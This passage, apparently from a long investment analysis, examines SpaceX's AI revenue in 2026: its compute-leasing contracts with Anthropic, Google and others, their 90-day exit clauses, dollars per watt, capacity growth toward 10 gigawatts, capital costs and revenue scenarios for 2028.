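After the third quarter, that target looked much less bold than it had in August. Average monthly revenue had risen from $2.6 billion to $4.9 billion. If it kept rising at that pace for the four months after August, it would reach about $7.9 billion in December, or $94 billion annualised. SpaceX would then fall slightly short of the target, and AI revenue would be well ahead of revenue from the rest of the company.

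Analysts were somewhat more cautious. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) gives their average revenue forecast in mid-August as $13 billion for the third quarter and $45.9 billion for all of 2026. Subtracting first-half revenue and the third-quarter forecast leaves about $20.4 billion for the fourth quarter. SpaceX then beat the third-quarter forecast by $1.6 billion, so the fourth-quarter figure is probably now too low. Even if it is right, AI would earn less than Connectivity and Space combined only if their revenue grew by 45% in three months.

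On the 20 October call, Johnsen said capital spending would rise from $19.6 billion in the third quarter to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth, Boucher reported. SpaceX probably wouldn't plan to spend about twice as much if it expected demand for its data centres to weaken soon. But equipment that arrives in November or December adds little to revenue in 2026, so the planned spending is better evidence about revenue in 2027.

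The claim is most at risk from a delay in new capacity or a dispute with one of the few large customers who rent SpaceX's data centres. If a big block of capacity came online six weeks late, AI could lose much of its expected revenue gain, though probably not its lead. If that left AI 10% ahead, Musk would be right that it exceeded the rest, but "significantly" would be debatable. A lead of 25% or more would satisfy most people. With other revenue at $8.8 billion, that would take about $11 billion of AI revenue, or 45% growth in the quarter.

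SpaceX should publish the answer early in 2027. It reported its second-quarter results 35 days after the quarter ended and its third-quarter results after only 20. That would suggest late January or early February, although auditors must check a full year's accounts, which can take longer. SpaceX announced the date of its August results only about two weeks ahead, in a notice to investors on 20 July (SpaceX, 2026).

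## Who pays SpaceX for AI, and on what terms

Two thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter came from one customer, almost certainly Anthropic. In its quarterly report, SpaceX called it "Customer B", a buyer of computing power that supplied 34.5% of the company's total revenue, or about $5.03 billion. A week later, Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic, citing one person familiar with the matter, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment.

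The accounts fit that report. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), Customer B supplied 19.5% of second-quarter revenue, about $1.52 billion, and 24.2% of revenue for the first nine months. The nine-month share is about $6.55 billion, which is what Customer B paid in the second and third quarters combined. It therefore paid SpaceX almost nothing from January to March, as expected of a customer that signed its first contract in May.

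Customer B also accounts for most of the growth that raised AI revenue above revenue from the rest of SpaceX. Its payments rose by $3.5 billion from the second quarter to the third, while total AI revenue rose by $5 billion.

### The rest of the AI revenue

SpaceX gives no separate figures for Grok, Cursor or X's subscriptions, and EconoTimes noted that the company also does not identify its cloud customers' industries. The first two rows of the table come from SpaceX's figures, and the rest are estimates.

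| Source | Revenue, Jul–Sep ($ billion) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Customer B, compute leasing | 5.03 | 34.5% of total revenue |
| Advertising on X | 0.54 | Published figure |
| Reflection AI, compute leasing | 0.45 | Reported fee of $150 million a month |
| Subscriptions to X and Grok | about 0.3 | Subscriber numbers from early 2026, at an assumed $10 a month for X and $30 for Grok |
| Cursor | 0.26 to 0.52 | 47 days of assumed annual sales of $2 billion to $4 billion |
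| Google's early payments, other leasing and business use of Grok | 0.7 to 1.0 | What remains |

On these assumptions, leasing brought in between 72% and 86% of AI revenue. Grok's share is small even if all the revenue in the last row came from Grok, which is unlikely because Google was already paying a reduced fee.

Advertising has held up better than some analysts expected. Around the time of the listing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) forecast that X would bring in $1.6 billion this year, 11% less than in 2025. In the third quarter, advertising revenue alone was running at about $2.2 billion a year. But X is now a minor part of the segment, so even a strong recovery in advertising would hardly affect Musk's forecasts.

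### The Anthropic agreements

SpaceX and Anthropic signed their first agreements on 3 May 2026. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the compute at Colossus 1, the original Memphis site, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia processors. SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus II, and Anthropic planned to use the rented chips mainly to run inference for Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX described the deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity" and said it expected to sign similar deals.

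SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May, when it made its prospectus public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the chips into service. Bloomberg put the total at nearly $45 billion (*Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). In its final prospectus of 12 June, SpaceX put the number of processors at about 325,000 and added that neither side could give notice during the first three months.

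SpaceX did not publish the reduced fee. If Customer B is Anthropic, Anthropic paid about $0.76 billion a month in May and June, roughly 60% of the full rate.

Three full months at $1.25 billion would have come to $3.75 billion, about half of AI revenue in the third quarter. Customer B paid $1.3 billion more than that. The likely reason is in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October for its planned share listing. Anthropic had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX between May and October. It expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. One agreement cannot be cancelled before January 2027 and another before March 2027. After those dates, either side can leave on 90 days' notice, as before.

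At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic's payments would not reach $120.5 billion until the second half of 2029. Cape Fear Advisors concluded that either the end date had moved beyond May or the phrase "up to" allowed for a total several billion dollars lower. On 10 November, TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) gave the same total, monthly fee and notice period.

SpaceX has said much less about these changes than Anthropic has. It has not named Anthropic in any filing since the June prospectus. In its third-quarter report, it described its cloud contracts only in general terms, as typically lasting three years and cancellable on 90 days' notice.

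### Google and the later contracts

Google signed its agreement with SpaceX on 5 June, and SpaceX published the terms the same day in a supplement to its prospectus. SpaceX's shares began trading a week later. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, a total of $30.4 billion, for about 110,000 Nvidia processors and supporting equipment. It paid a reduced fee while SpaceX installed the processors.

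Google's agreement also required SpaceX to provide the processors by 30 September. If SpaceX was still late after a one-month grace period, Google could cancel or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. After 31 December 2026, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX seems to have delivered, since *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reported on 28 November that Google was already paying the full $920 million a month. Musk said that Google wanted more compute.

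SpaceX has at least one smaller leasing customer, the AI developer Reflection AI, which pays $150 million a month to use Nvidia's GB300 processors. It may also have a large customer it has not named. According to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026), Johnsen told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that SpaceX had just closed another contract, worth $1.11 billion a month from 1 December. The article mentioned speculation that the customer was OpenAI.

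The $1.11 billion contract signed in September and starting in December could just as well be with Anthropic. Anthropic's monthly fee was due to rise by about $1.85 billion between the June terms and December, an increase large enough to include the contract. Adding the two amounts together may therefore count the same money twice.

The difference could decide whether SpaceX reaches its target of $100 billion in annualised revenue by December, which requires $8.3 billion that month. The leases should bring in about $4.2 billion that month if the new contract is part of Anthropic's expansion, and about $5.3 billion if it is separate. Starlink and launches might add $2.7 billion, and advertising, Cursor and subscriptions about $0.5 billion. Total revenue would then be about $7.4 billion in the first case and $8.5 billion in the second. Anthropic would supply 74% of leasing revenue in the first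 case and 59% in the second, so SpaceX depends heavily on it either way.

### What a lease with a 90-day exit is worth

Customers have firmly committed to less than a fifth of the headline totals. The table shows the most each customer would have to pay before it could leave, using the full monthly fee. The last row counts only payments from December. Its range is wide because Anthropic did not say how the $3.1 billion is divided between its agreements or on which day in January or March it can first give notice.

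| Contract | Headline total | Earliest end | Firm payments at the full fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | about $45 billion | Early November 2026 | $7.5 billion |
| Google | $30.4 billion | End of March 2027 | $5.5 billion |
| Anthropic, October terms | up to $120.5 billion | April to June 2027 | $12 billion to $22 billion |

Cape Fear Advisors estimated the firm part of the two original contracts at no more than about $9 billion. That estimate predated the final prospectus, which ruled out termination notice during the first three months of Anthropic's contract. Including those months raises the figure to about $13 billion.

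SpaceX seems to count in a similar way. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) reported $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from its cloud agreements, although the headline totals for Anthropic and Google alone were $75 billion. Six months of full fees from Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI would be $13.9 billion. The two figures may be close partly by chance, but SpaceX was clearly not treating three years of fees as secured.

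Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceX by giving notice, so SpaceX would lose revenue if rents for AI chips fell. If the market rent for Anthropic's chips dropped by 30% in mid-2027, Anthropic could give notice or ask for a lower price, and SpaceX would end up with about $2.2 billion a month, from Anthropic or another customer. Under a fixed three-year lease, SpaceX would still collect $3.1 billion a month. The difference is about $11 billion over a year.

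SpaceX benefits from the exit clause if rents rise, because it can give notice and charge more. In practice, the contract is close to renting at the market price with a delay of a few months. Rents for a particular chip usually fall as newer chips do the same work with less electricity, so an investor should value the later years of these leases well below the stated fee, even if they expect every customer to stay.

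Musk wrote on 28 May that the short term of the Anthropic deal "was our request, not Anthropic's" and that if compute became very scarce, SpaceX "might need it back". That is believable, since SpaceX has its own models to train. But SpaceX's reason for wanting the exit clause doesn't reduce the risk, because Anthropic and Google can use it too.

SpaceX's costs are much less flexible than its income. It pays for these data centres through capital commitments it cannot cancel, as The Primer Desk (2026) pointed out in an analysis of the second-quarter accounts. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would still own the chips and owe its suppliers for those on order.

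How much a 90-day exit matters depends on how quickly the equipment pays for itself. Executives told investors that each AI investment pays for itself within a year, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. If so, a customer who stays for six months covers about half the cost, and SpaceX needs only another six months of rent from any customer to recover the rest. If payback takes four years, the 90-day exit is a serious weakness.

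### Could SpaceX find other tenants?

SpaceX has told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it could easily replace Anthropic as a customer. SEC staff asked in May whether SpaceX should publish its agreements with Anthropic in full. Companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX replied on 1 June that it did not depend on the Anthropic contracts, because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" given the shortage, or used for its own models.

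That reply helped SpaceX keep the contracts private, so it is not neutral evidence about the market. It also dates from when Anthropic had been paying for less than a month. Customer B now supplies more of SpaceX's revenue than the US government, which had long been its largest customer. SpaceX could still be right in principle, since a company with other customers waiting does not depend on any one of them. But it would now have to replace $3.1 billion a month instead of $1.25 billion.

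Events since June mostly support SpaceX. Anthropic agreed to buy more capacity and to multiply its monthly fee by two and a half within about five months. SpaceX also signed the contract that Johnsen announced in September, although it is unclear who the customer was. Musk says Google is interested in more compute too, but he benefits from saying so.

Rental prices are harder to interpret. Anthropic's original fee works out to about $3,800 per processor a month and Google's to about $8,400. Root, in *Inside Alphabet's Massive $920 Million Monthly AI Deal With SpaceX*, took the difference as a sign that AI computing was getting more expensive. Some of the gap may well come from the hardware, because Colossus 1 contains many of Nvidia's older H100 and H200 processors, which rent for less than recent ones. Two contracts signed a month apart, for different mixes of chips and during the same shortage,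 cannot establish a trend.

Before the expansion, PitchBook (2026) estimated that a sudden move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, technical changes and slower service. That would discourage Anthropic from leaving over a small difference in price. But it equals at most about seven weeks of the December fee, so the savings from a large fall in rents would easily outweigh it.

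The bigger uncertainty is whether Anthropic can keep paying. Its fee to SpaceX will come to about $37 billion a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $33 billion at an annual rate, and that its computing bill from all suppliers could reach $750 billion in the coming years. Anthropic's revenue is growing very fast and may soon cover the SpaceX fee comfortably, but until then the company needs investors to keep funding it.

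SpaceX's argument about finding new tenants is weakest if Anthropic leaves because AI products are selling badly or investors have stopped funding growth. Other AI developers would then be cutting back too, and SpaceX would be looking for tenants at the same time as its competitors. SpaceX could probably rent out the space again if Anthropic left because it had found cheaper chips elsewhere, though very few companies can spend $3 billion a month on rented chips in any case.

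### Cursor and Grok

SpaceX ultimately wants to do more with its chips than lease them out. It bought Cursor for $60 billion in shares, in its words, "to accelerate the AI enterprise opportunity", meaning sales to businesses. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the April option had committed SpaceX to either buying Cursor or paying $10 billion.

SpaceX paid 15 to 30 times Cursor's annual revenue, assuming sales of $2 billion to $4 billion. That is a high price, but SpaceX paid in shares that were valued at about 50 times its own annualised revenue in early August. Existing shareholders gave up around 3.5% of the company and, on those sales figures, gained more revenue per share. Whether it was a good bargain depends on how fast Cursor grows and how much it pays for the models behind its product.

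Cursor gives SpaceX a large group of programmers who already pay for AI, which Grok had struggled to attract. SpaceX can promote Grok to them and learn from how they use it. But they chose Cursor partly because it works with models from several developers, and many would probably object if SpaceX pushed them towards a weaker model. Cursor's success would therefore not show that Grok had caught up.

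Grok still trailed its main rivals when Musk gave his talk. SpaceX had released Grok 4.5 in July and called it its "most powerful AI model yet", which compares it only with the company's own earlier models. SpaceX has been training the next version, Grok 5, at Colossus II since at least May, and the ranking could change quickly if Grok 5 performs well.

Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX because it expects Claude to earn more than the rent. If Grok could earn as much per chip, SpaceX would make more by using the chips itself. Renting currently looks like the better deal for most of SpaceX's capacity, which suggests that Grok would earn less per chip than Anthropic expects Claude to.

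A company that rents out chips can grow very large, but it needs more equipment to increase revenue, and competition from other providers limits what it can charge. A company with a leading model can charge for the quality of the model's work and keep what is left after paying for chips, but it also has to fund research and may lose its lead within months. Leasing spares SpaceX that risk because it gets paid whichever developer wins, as long as the winner still needs to rent chips. SpaceX now has the steadier leasing business, though the enormous values Musk talks about are easier to imagine for a company with a leading model.

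The two plans also compete for the same hardware. If Grok 5 did very well, SpaceX would want to take capacity back from its tenants, which the 90-day clause would allow. Revenue might fall at first, until Grok's sales replaced the lost rent. A drop in leasing could therefore mean that SpaceX's AI business was doing much better or much worse, and investors would need to know whether SpaceX or its tenants had given notice.

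### Who pays in the end

SpaceX's tenants are all AI developers, so whether their demand lasts depends on their own customers. Craig Moffett of the research firm MoffettNathanson argued in an interview published on 22 October that the AI investment boom ultimately requires businesses outside the technology sector to pay for AI products, EconoTimes reported. Technology companies can buy from each other for a while with investors' money. To keep paying for data centres year after year, they need banks, hospitals, manufacturers and other businesses to spend more on AI, which those customers will do only if it saves or earns them money.

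SpaceX's accounts can't show whether this is happening, because they don't show where the AI developers get the money they pay SpaceX. Better evidence would come from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's rapid growth suggests that many people find Claude worth paying for, but a software start-up that spends its investors' money on Claude is still part of the circle Moffett described.

The research firm Gartner estimated that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030 but will take in at most $3.6 trillion in AI-linked revenue, a gap of at least $4.9 trillion, according to a summary by EconoTimes. Gartner also expected more than 80% of neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to lose their independence by 2030.

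Gartner's estimate is hard to reconcile with SpaceX's plans. SpaceX aims for $1 trillion of revenue in 2030. If nearly all of that came from AI, SpaceX would collect in one year more than a quarter of what Gartner expects the whole industry to take in through 2030. Either SpaceX will fall far short or Gartner has badly underestimated demand. An underestimate is quite possible because AI revenue has often beaten forecasts this year, including SpaceX's own in both of its first two quarters as a listed company.

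Musk has responded to worries about a shake-out by saying that SpaceX would survive one. He wrote on X that lenders had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, and argued that Starlink and the launch business made SpaceX safer than the neoclouds. He exaggerated how far lenders had pulled back, since CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, attracted more than $8 billion of orders for a $4.3 billion loan in early December, according to a headline carried by Newsquawk.

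Musk has a better case on the second part, because Starlink's profits would help SpaceX keep its data centres through a slump and perhaps buy others cheaply. But a slump would also reduce the value of the AI business and make Starlink a larger part of SpaceX's value. Musk expects the businesses he cites as protection against a collapse in AI to make up 1% of the company's value by 2031.

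## Can 10 gigawatts bring in $300 billion to $500 billion a year?

SpaceX aims to have 10 gigawatts (10 billion watts) of compute by the end of 2027. Musk expects each watt to bring in $30 to $50 a year, which gives $300 billion to $500 billion. At its third-quarter pace, the AI segment takes in about $30 billion a year, so its revenue would have to grow at least tenfold.

The first full year at that level would be 2028, because chips that SpaceX switches on in December 2027 earn only a month's revenue in 2027. Suppose SpaceX starts 2027 with 2.75 gigawatts and adds capacity evenly until it has 10. It would average about 6.4 gigawatts over the year, which would earn $190 billion to $320 billion at Musk's prices. That estimate is slightly high, because tenants pay reduced fees while SpaceX installs their chips. Musk could truthfully report annualised revenue of $300 billion in December 2027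 even if SpaceX took in far less over the year.

### What tenants pay per watt

Google's contract gives the clearest price, at $11 billion a year for about 110,000 processors, or roughly $100,000 each. Anthropic's original contract covers about 325,000 processors and works out to $46,000 each.

Converting these to dollars per watt requires knowing how much power a processor draws. Cape Fear Advisors assumed 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts, including each processor's share of the surrounding computer equipment. SpaceX counts its gigawatts the same way, so Musk's $30 to $50 per watt should be compared with the middle column of the table. The last column is based on the assumption that cooling and losses add a quarter to the power draw.

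| Contract | Yearly fee per processor | Dollars per watt, as SpaceX counts watts | Dollars per watt with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $100,000 | $50 to $72 | $40 to $57 |
| Anthropic, June terms | $46,000 | $23 to $33 | $18 to $26 |

For Google the lower end of the range is more likely, because SpaceX's figures for recent processors at Colossus II come to 2.0 kilowatts each, which gives $50 a watt. Anthropic has a mixture of processors. Colossus 1 has over 220,000 of them and more than 300 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. If Anthropic's other 105,000 or so are recent ones that draw 2.0 kilowatts each, it was renting about half a gigawatt for $29 a watt.

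So the two contracts fall almost exactly at the two ends of Musk's range. His guess was for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which do more work per watt and so should rent for more.

Anthropic has since expanded its contract to about $3.1 billion a month, but neither company has said how much capacity that buys. At Google's price, the additional $1.85 billion a month would pay for a little over 0.4 gigawatts, which would bring Anthropic's total to just under a gigawatt.

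These prices are much less certain to last. On the August call Johnsen said the terms had improved with each agreement, and that in July alone SpaceX had signed leases worth another $6.7 billion over six months. Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan asked whether SpaceX could keep charging a premium. Musk replied that memory chips were the main constraint on the industry. He said their output was growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% or more, so prices should rise. That argument is good only as long as the shortage lasts, and SpaceX and its competitors are all spending heavily to end it. Most of the revenue in Musk's calculation would also come from capacity that nobody has rented yet.

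### What the average watt earns

Musk applied his price to every watt SpaceX will own, but the average watt now earns much less than a rented one. Annualised third-quarter AI revenue comes to $22 a watt on the 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX had at the end of June, or $18 a watt on the 1.7 gigawatts it had at the end of September. SpaceX added the chips during the quarter, so about $20 is a fair estimate. Cape Fear Advisors put the current figure at about $15.

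The $20 includes advertising on X, subscriptions and the estimated sales from Cursor, which have little to do with data centres. Without them, it falls to about $16.

SpaceX keeps many of its chips for Grok, and others had only just arrived or were waiting for a tenant. Compute leasing brought in an estimated $5.4 billion to $6.5 billion in the quarter. If tenants had half the chips, they were paying an annualized $28 to $34 per watt, which is consistent with the contracts. So around half of SpaceX's compute probably earned no rent over the summer.

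That idle half explains how AI revenue could grow so quickly. Revenue rose ninefold from the first quarter to the third, while capacity rose by 70%. SpaceX was mostly renting out chips it already had or was about to install, and it can only fill that idle capacity once. Revenue will now depend much more on adding capacity, which costs far more than leasing out existing chips.

Average revenue per watt should still rise this winter, with Google paying in full and Anthropic nearly in full. The earlier estimates put AI revenue for December at $4.7 billion to $5.8 billion. If SpaceX has 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by then, that would be an annual rate of $19 to $28 per watt, still below the bottom of Musk's range.

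Musk expects to use about 10% of compute to train Grok. Training brings in no revenue directly, so the other 90% would have to earn $33 a watt for the whole to average $30. SpaceX doesn't have to rent out all of that 90%. On the October earnings call, Musk said that Grok Bot, the set of agents SpaceX launched in August, was growing faster than any product he had ever seen and might eventually take up most of the company's compute, according to the Chinese text in 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). He gave no revenue for it. If he is right, SpaceX's revenue per watt will depend more on what businesses pay for an AI worker and less on rents, and it could be well above $50 or well below $30.

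Without a success of that kind, SpaceX needs many more tenants. Anthropic's December fee comes to about $37 billion a year, so $300 billion a year would take about eight tenants of that size.

### From 1.7 gigawatts to 10

SpaceX has built quickly so far, but it would have to build several times faster to reach 10 gigawatts on time.

| Date | Compute, gigawatts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.4 | Reported |
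| September 2025 | 0.6 | Reported |
| March 2026 | 1.0 | Reported |
| June 2026 | 1.4 | Reported |
| September 2026 | 1.7 | Reported |
| October 2026 | nearly 2 | Johnsen's forecast |
| December 2026 | 2.5 to 3 | Forecast on the October call |
| December 2027 | 10 | Musk's aim in August |
| December 2027 | 13 or more | Musk's forecast in October |

The September figure and Johnsen's forecasts come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). SpaceX added 0.3 gigawatts in the third quarter, down from 0.4 in the second. At that pace it would end the year at 2.0 gigawatts, the threshold for its August target of "over 2 gigawatts", but it has since raised that target. The next capacity figure in its accounts will be for the end of December.

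The new target for 2026 looks achievable. Musk said SpaceX would install about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors a month for the rest of the year. At 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts per processor, three months of installations would add 0.8 to 1.2 gigawatts, bringing the total to 2.5 to 2.9 gigawatts.

The target for 2027 is harder to reconcile with what Musk said. According to 金融界, he expected SpaceX to keep up the same pace of 200,000 processors a month next year, mainly with Rubin processors. That makes 2.4 million processors over the year, which would draw only 3.4 to 4.8 gigawatts at the current power draw per processor. Even if each Rubin processor draws 50% more than the highest-power processor in use today, the year's total is only about 7 gigawatts. Yet Musk was confident of adding 10, and said he would be "surprised if we brought on less than 13 gigawatts" in total by the end of 2027. Perhaps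 he meant the monthly number as a minimum. Taken literally, it would leave SpaceX with a total of between 6 and 10 gigawatts.

Adding 10 gigawatts in a year means adding more than 0.8 a month, about eight times the third-quarter rate. Musk also saw a small chance of more than 20 gigawatts in 2027. In August he said the figure "may" be closer to 10 than 5, and in October, after a quarter in which construction slowed slightly, he said 13 or more.

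### Power, permits and memory

Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, and cooling the chips takes additional power. Musk plans for much more power than the chips need. If cooling and losses add a quarter to the chips' power use, the 15 gigawatts of power and cooling that he expected in August could support 12 gigawatts of compute. That is enough for the August target but slightly short of the October one. By October, though, Musk was planning to add 20 gigawatts of power and cooling in 2027 alone.

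SpaceX does much of this work itself. In *SpaceX*, an optimistic investor's account, Heffernan (2026) pointed to a power plant in Southaven and a bank of Megapacks, Tesla's large batteries. SpaceX also casts its own turbine blades, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That may let it avoid the wait for turbines, but it can't shorten the wait for permits. Musk said nothing about permits when Adam Jonas asked about them in August.

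SpaceX also appears to be short of workers at its two main sites, Memphis and Southaven, even before the much larger expansion planned for next year. In early October it offered employees 20% extra pay to spend six weeks at either site, according to EconoTimes's summary of a Business Insider report. Construction experience was an advantage. Musk said he was often in Memphis four days a week.

In August Musk said memory was holding AI back, and in October he said it was power, cooling and infrastructure more than chips. He could be right both times if Nvidia gives SpaceX priority. But a memory shortage also makes his revenue forecast harder to reach, because the shortage that keeps rents at $30 to $50 a watt makes 10 gigawatts hard to get. If memory output grows by only 20% a year, SpaceX can't triple or quadruple its compute in 2027 unless other buyers go without.

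### Building only on Nvidia

Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX was "exclusive to NVIDIA" for its processors because he considered Rubin the best design. Using one supplier lets SpaceX's crews install the same equipment repeatedly, and SpaceX can move capacity between tenants because they already know how to use Nvidia's chips. SpaceX may also get its deliveries first because it is a large, loyal customer.

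One supplier, Nvidia, also controls how fast SpaceX can grow. Ten gigawatts would power about 5 million processors at 2.0 kilowatts each. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that the chips for SpaceX's October plan would cost between 29% and 58% of Nvidia's current annual revenue. Nvidia's largest direct customer now accounts for 16% of that revenue. Nvidia's sales will presumably grow, reducing SpaceX's share, but Nvidia would still have to favour SpaceX heavily over long-standing customers. Musk expects a large share of Nvidia's output next year, but he hasn't said that Nvidia has signed an agreement to provide it.

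Dependence on one supplier also affects the price. If memory gets more expensive, Nvidia can pass on the cost, and SpaceX has no other chip to use instead. Google designs its own AI chips, which gives it some protection. SpaceX's alternative is Terafab, Musk's planned chip factory, but it is not due to produce in volume until around the third quarter of 2028, which is too late for the 10-gigawatt target.

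### What a gigawatt costs

SpaceX's capital spending has risen each quarter this year. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) reports that it was $18.4 billion in the second quarter, including $15.8 billion for AI, while analysts had expected a total of about $13 billion. A year earlier, it was $2.8 billion. Bavto (2026) calculated that SpaceX was spending $13 on data centres for every $1 on rockets.

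Johnsen said in August that the next two quarters would be "very similar". The third-quarter figure of $19.6 billion was in line with that, but in October he forecast $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter, about double what he had suggested less than three months before. That would bring the total for the year to between $83 billion and $88 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors estimated that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs SpaceX between $22.5 billion and $34.5 billion. For the lower figure, it took the bottom of the fourth-quarter spending range, assumed that AI gets the same share as in the third quarter, and divided by the most capacity SpaceX expects to add. This is probably too low, because SpaceX also gets equipment through leases and had $5 billion more in unpaid bills at the end of the quarter than at the start. For the higher figure, it divided the $58.8 billion SpaceX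 has spent on AI equipment by the 1.7 gigawatts it has. This is probably too high, because some of the money went into data centres that aren't finished. Comparable figures for other companies that rent out AI computing are around $28 billion to $37 billion.

At those prices, going from 2.75 gigawatts to 10 would cost between $163 billion and $250 billion in 2027. Reaching 13 would cost at least $225 billion and perhaps $362 billion. Musk hopes to lower the cost with a simplified version of Nvidia's 72-processor rack, which SpaceX is designing for its satellites and also plans to use on the ground.

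Analysts don't seem to expect spending on that scale so soon. Before the October results, forecasts cited by Gerut put SpaceX's total capital spending at about $70 billion for 2026 and $197.4 billion for 2028. The 2026 forecast is already too low, given the fourth-quarter guidance. Even the 2028 forecast, which includes $22.8 billion for Connectivity, is less than the lowest estimate of what SpaceX would need to spend on AI alone in 2027 to reach 13 gigawatts.

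### Whether the chips pay for themselves in time

A cost of $1 billion per gigawatt equals $1 per watt, so costs can be compared directly with rent. At Google's rent of $50 a watt per year, SpaceX recovers its cost of $22.5 to $34.5 a watt in five to eight months, before electricity and other running costs. At Anthropic's original $29, it takes nine to fourteen months. Johnsen's claim that new AI investment pays for itself in under a year is therefore believable for a lease like Google's, provided the chips go straight into use. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* put the payback on Anthropic's deal at no more than about two months, which is incompatible with what SpaceX has spent.

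Payback is slower for the AI segment as a whole. The segment earned $4.95 billion in the third quarter before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other items. At that rate, SpaceX would need about three years to recover the $58.8 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because it includes unfinished data centres and the cost of developing Grok, but those are real costs of the business Musk describes.

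Three years is uncomfortably close to the time AI chips take to lose much of their value. Old chips usually still work, but newer ones do more with the same electricity, so owners have good reason to replace the old ones early when power is scarce. If 10 gigawatts cost $225 billion to $345 billion and lasted five years, SpaceX would use up $45 billion to $69 billion of equipment a year, or $75 billion to $115 billion if it lasted three years. The true number is somewhat lower because buildings and power plants last longer. SpaceX could afford this on $300 billion of revenue, but it would be a heavy burden on $150 billion.

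Small AI models keep getting better, and Musk told analysts that even an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, might one day do work comparable to a human engineer's. Old chips would then become more useful as the software improved. That may happen, but if a newer chip can do the work of ten such engineers with the same electricity, few customers will pay much to rent the old one.

SpaceX also has to pay for the chips before they bring in any revenue. It had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, after the share listing and a $25 billion bond sale at an average interest rate of nearly 5.9%. If it averages 8 gigawatts in 2027, earns $25 a watt in revenue and keeps the same margin before depreciation as in the third quarter, about 65%, AI would generate about $130 billion. That is less than 60% of the lowest estimate of the cost of reaching 13 gigawatts. SpaceX would have to cover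 the rest with its savings, Starlink's profits and borrowing.

The analysts cited by Gerut forecast that SpaceX's debt will reach $350 billion in 2029, nearly seven times their figure for 2025. At the rate on this year's bonds, the interest would be about $20 billion a year. A business with $300 billion of revenue could easily pay that, but lenders have to decide in 2027 whether to lend, while much of the revenue is still a forecast and tenants can leave at short notice.

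### Three cases for 2028

The table combines capacity, price and use. "Share earning" means the part of SpaceX's compute that tenants rent or that runs paid products. The cases are rough judgements and, for simplicity, assume capacity stays constant throughout 2028.

| Case | Compute, gigawatts | Dollars per earning watt | Share earning | AI revenue in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | $20 | 60% | $72 billion |
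| Middle | 8 | $30 | 75% | $180 billion |
| High | 13 | $50 | 90% | $585 billion |
| Musk's sum | 10 | $30 to $50 | 100% | $300 billion to $500 billion |

In the low case, SpaceX installs 200,000 processors a month, rents fall by about a third from Anthropic's original price, and many chips stand idle. AI revenue would then barely exceed the $56 billion to $70 billion annual rate expected this December. The middle case keeps today's lower price and fills more of the capacity. At six times the third quarter's pace, it would be one of the fastest expansions any company has managed, but it would still fall $120 billion short of the bottom of Musk's range. The high case needs the October target, Google's price and almost full use.

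If SpaceX rents out 10 gigawatts at $30 billion per gigawatt a year, and nine-tenths of it is earning, it would take in $270 billion a year. A price of about $33 billion would raise that to $300 billion, so $300 billion is possible if SpaceX gets the capacity on time and rents hold up. The capacity is the least certain of these assumptions. Reaching $500 billion would require nearly everything to go right.

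The target of $100 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 is much nearer and rests mostly on contracts that SpaceX has signed. It is weak evidence of whether the later targets are realistic, because SpaceX could get most of the way there by renting out chips it already had. In October Musk added that annualised revenue could reach between $500 billion and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and ended his remarks "on that crazy note". If all of that revenue came from AI running on 13 gigawatts, it would amount to $38 to $77 a watt. The top of that range is about 50% higher than the highest price he had guessed in August.

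Suppose SpaceX has $1 trillion of actual revenue in 2030, with $900 billion of it from AI. At the middle case's price and use, it would need 40 gigawatts for the whole year, five times the 8 gigawatts it has in that case for 2028. The extra 32 gigawatts would cost $720 billion to $1.1 trillion at today's prices, and SpaceX would have to spend nearly all of that before 2030 began. At the high case's price and use, it would need only 20 gigawatts.

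## The plan to run AI in orbit

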